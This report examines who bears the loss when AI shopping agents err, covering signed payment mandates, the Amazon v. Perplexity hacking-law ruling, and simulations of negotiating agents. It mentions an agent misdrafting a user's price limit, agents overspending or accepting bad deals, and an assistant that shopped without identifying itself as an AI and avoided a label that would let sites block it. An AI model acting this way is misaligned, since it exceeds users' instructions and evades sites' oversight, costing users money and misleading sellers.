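Payment companies are trying to give sellers evidence of what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digital records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. If she is present at checkout, she signs the final basket, including the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs conditions in advance, such as the type of product, a price limit and an expiry date.

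The seller's software can verify that the signature matches the user's key, that nobody has altered the mandate since she signed it, and that the order meets any conditions code can check. But it can't verify that the mandate records what she wanted. The agent may have drafted it from her request and turned "under £200" into "maximum payment: £200", which the first of several £200 instalments would satisfy. Separate fields for the total cost and repeat payments would prevent this error, but they wouldn't stop the agent from buying a £150 printer that doesn't work with her laptop. Even if the final basket shows "£200 a month", she may sign it without reading it, as people often do with permission prompts.

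A mandate can help either side in a dispute. If it limits the user to one payment, the seller can see from it that a monthly plan is a mistake. If it includes the monthly plan and carries her signature, she will struggle to claim she didn't agree to it.

American law might give the seller another reason to check. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by doing the same. Checking mandates could count as such a procedure. But the rule covers errors in transmission between the parties, and a court might hold that this error happened earlier, when the agent chose the plan.

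### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known ruling on shopping agents concerns hacking law, not contracts. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant was browsing and buying in customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, on the ground that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

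The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity's AI agents on August 4. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the federal anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person. The assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. The judges were concerned that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute had also urged them to reject Amazon's reading (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

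The court did not decide whether the user is also the one who buys, though that seems natural if she is the one who visits Amazon. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result depended on the user's own browser sending every request to Amazon, so an agent that runs on its provider's servers might be treated differently. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

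In a passage quoted by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the judges in the case observed that the assistant relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as on the user. That gives some support to the view that providers should share the loss from a mistaken order. Perplexity had also declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. A seller who can't tell that an agent is ordering has less reason to suspect an agent's mistake, so a user whose agent hides what it is may have a weaker defence.

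### Agents that bargain

Agents can also make bad deals without breaking any instruction. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models negotiate with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got much better results for their users than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market and found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more from replying quickly than from offering better quality.

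Overspending a stated budget raises the same questions as the printer example, but taking the first acceptable offer does not. If the agent pays £190 for a printer that another shop sells for £120, it has done what the user asked, and people can rarely get out of a contract just because it was a poor bargain. These losses could add up to more than those from the occasional wrong order, and users couldn't recover them under any rule about mistakes. However, the simulations don't show how often real users lose money this way.

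### Who should bear the loss

People who think the purchase should bind the user point out that she chose the agent, gave it access to her money, and benefits when it finds a good price. The seller can't see her instructions. If she could cancel whenever her agent had misunderstood her, she could also claim a misunderstanding whenever she changed her mind, and honest sellers would have to raise their prices to cover the returns. This argument is strong when the seller had no warning, but weak when the seller ignored a mandate that contradicted the order.

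Many consumers already have the right to undo a typing error, and advocates of consumer protection can argue for extending it to agents' errors, because a person who delegates the typing is no more careless than one who types badly. Sellers could avoid most disputes by asking for a separate confirmation before any repeat payment, and a cancellation period that started when the user first learned of the order would help people who find out late. The drawback is that sellers would pay for errors in software they didn't choose. The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, adopted rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for contracts between businesses, but the institute has not yet approved them.

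Others would let the seller keep the contract but make the agent's provider compensate the user. Suppose one purchase in 2,000 turns into an unwanted subscription, at an average loss of £100. That averages 5p per purchase, so it isn't worth the user spending half a minute, valued at 11p, checking each one. For a provider whose agents make a million purchases a month, users' losses would total £50,000 a month, and the provider could prevent most of them by writing one rule that blocks subscriptions unless the user has asked for one. Making the provider bear the losses gives it a reason to write that rule.

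This argument is good when the error contradicts a clear instruction. It is weaker when the instruction was vague, because the provider can't know what the user meant, and weaker still when she approved the final basket. The provider's contract may also block or limit the claim. A liability cap like OpenAI's might not cover even two payments on the printer. UNCITRAL's Model Law deals only with the buyer and seller, so it leaves such claims to other law.

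### Rulings that would settle the matter

The most useful ruling would come from a case much like the printer's, in which a consumer set a clear limit, her agent exceeded it, and the seller had no warning. If an appeals court held her to the contract, it would confirm that the rules for simple ordering programs also apply to language models. An American court would also have to decide whether "an error made by the individual" can include an error by her agent. If it can, consumers in nearly every state already have a right to cancel if the seller offered no chance to correct the order.

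Courts would then need to rule on a seller that received a mandate and shipped an order that violated it. If the seller loses, every seller that accepts mandates will have to check orders against them. A user's claim against a provider would test whether a cap like that is enforceable when an agent has spent thousands against instructions. A dispute over a deal between two language models would show whether courts outside Singapore follow the majority in *Quoine* and look for a programmer's knowledge, or follow Mance and ask what a reasonable person would have thought of the deal.
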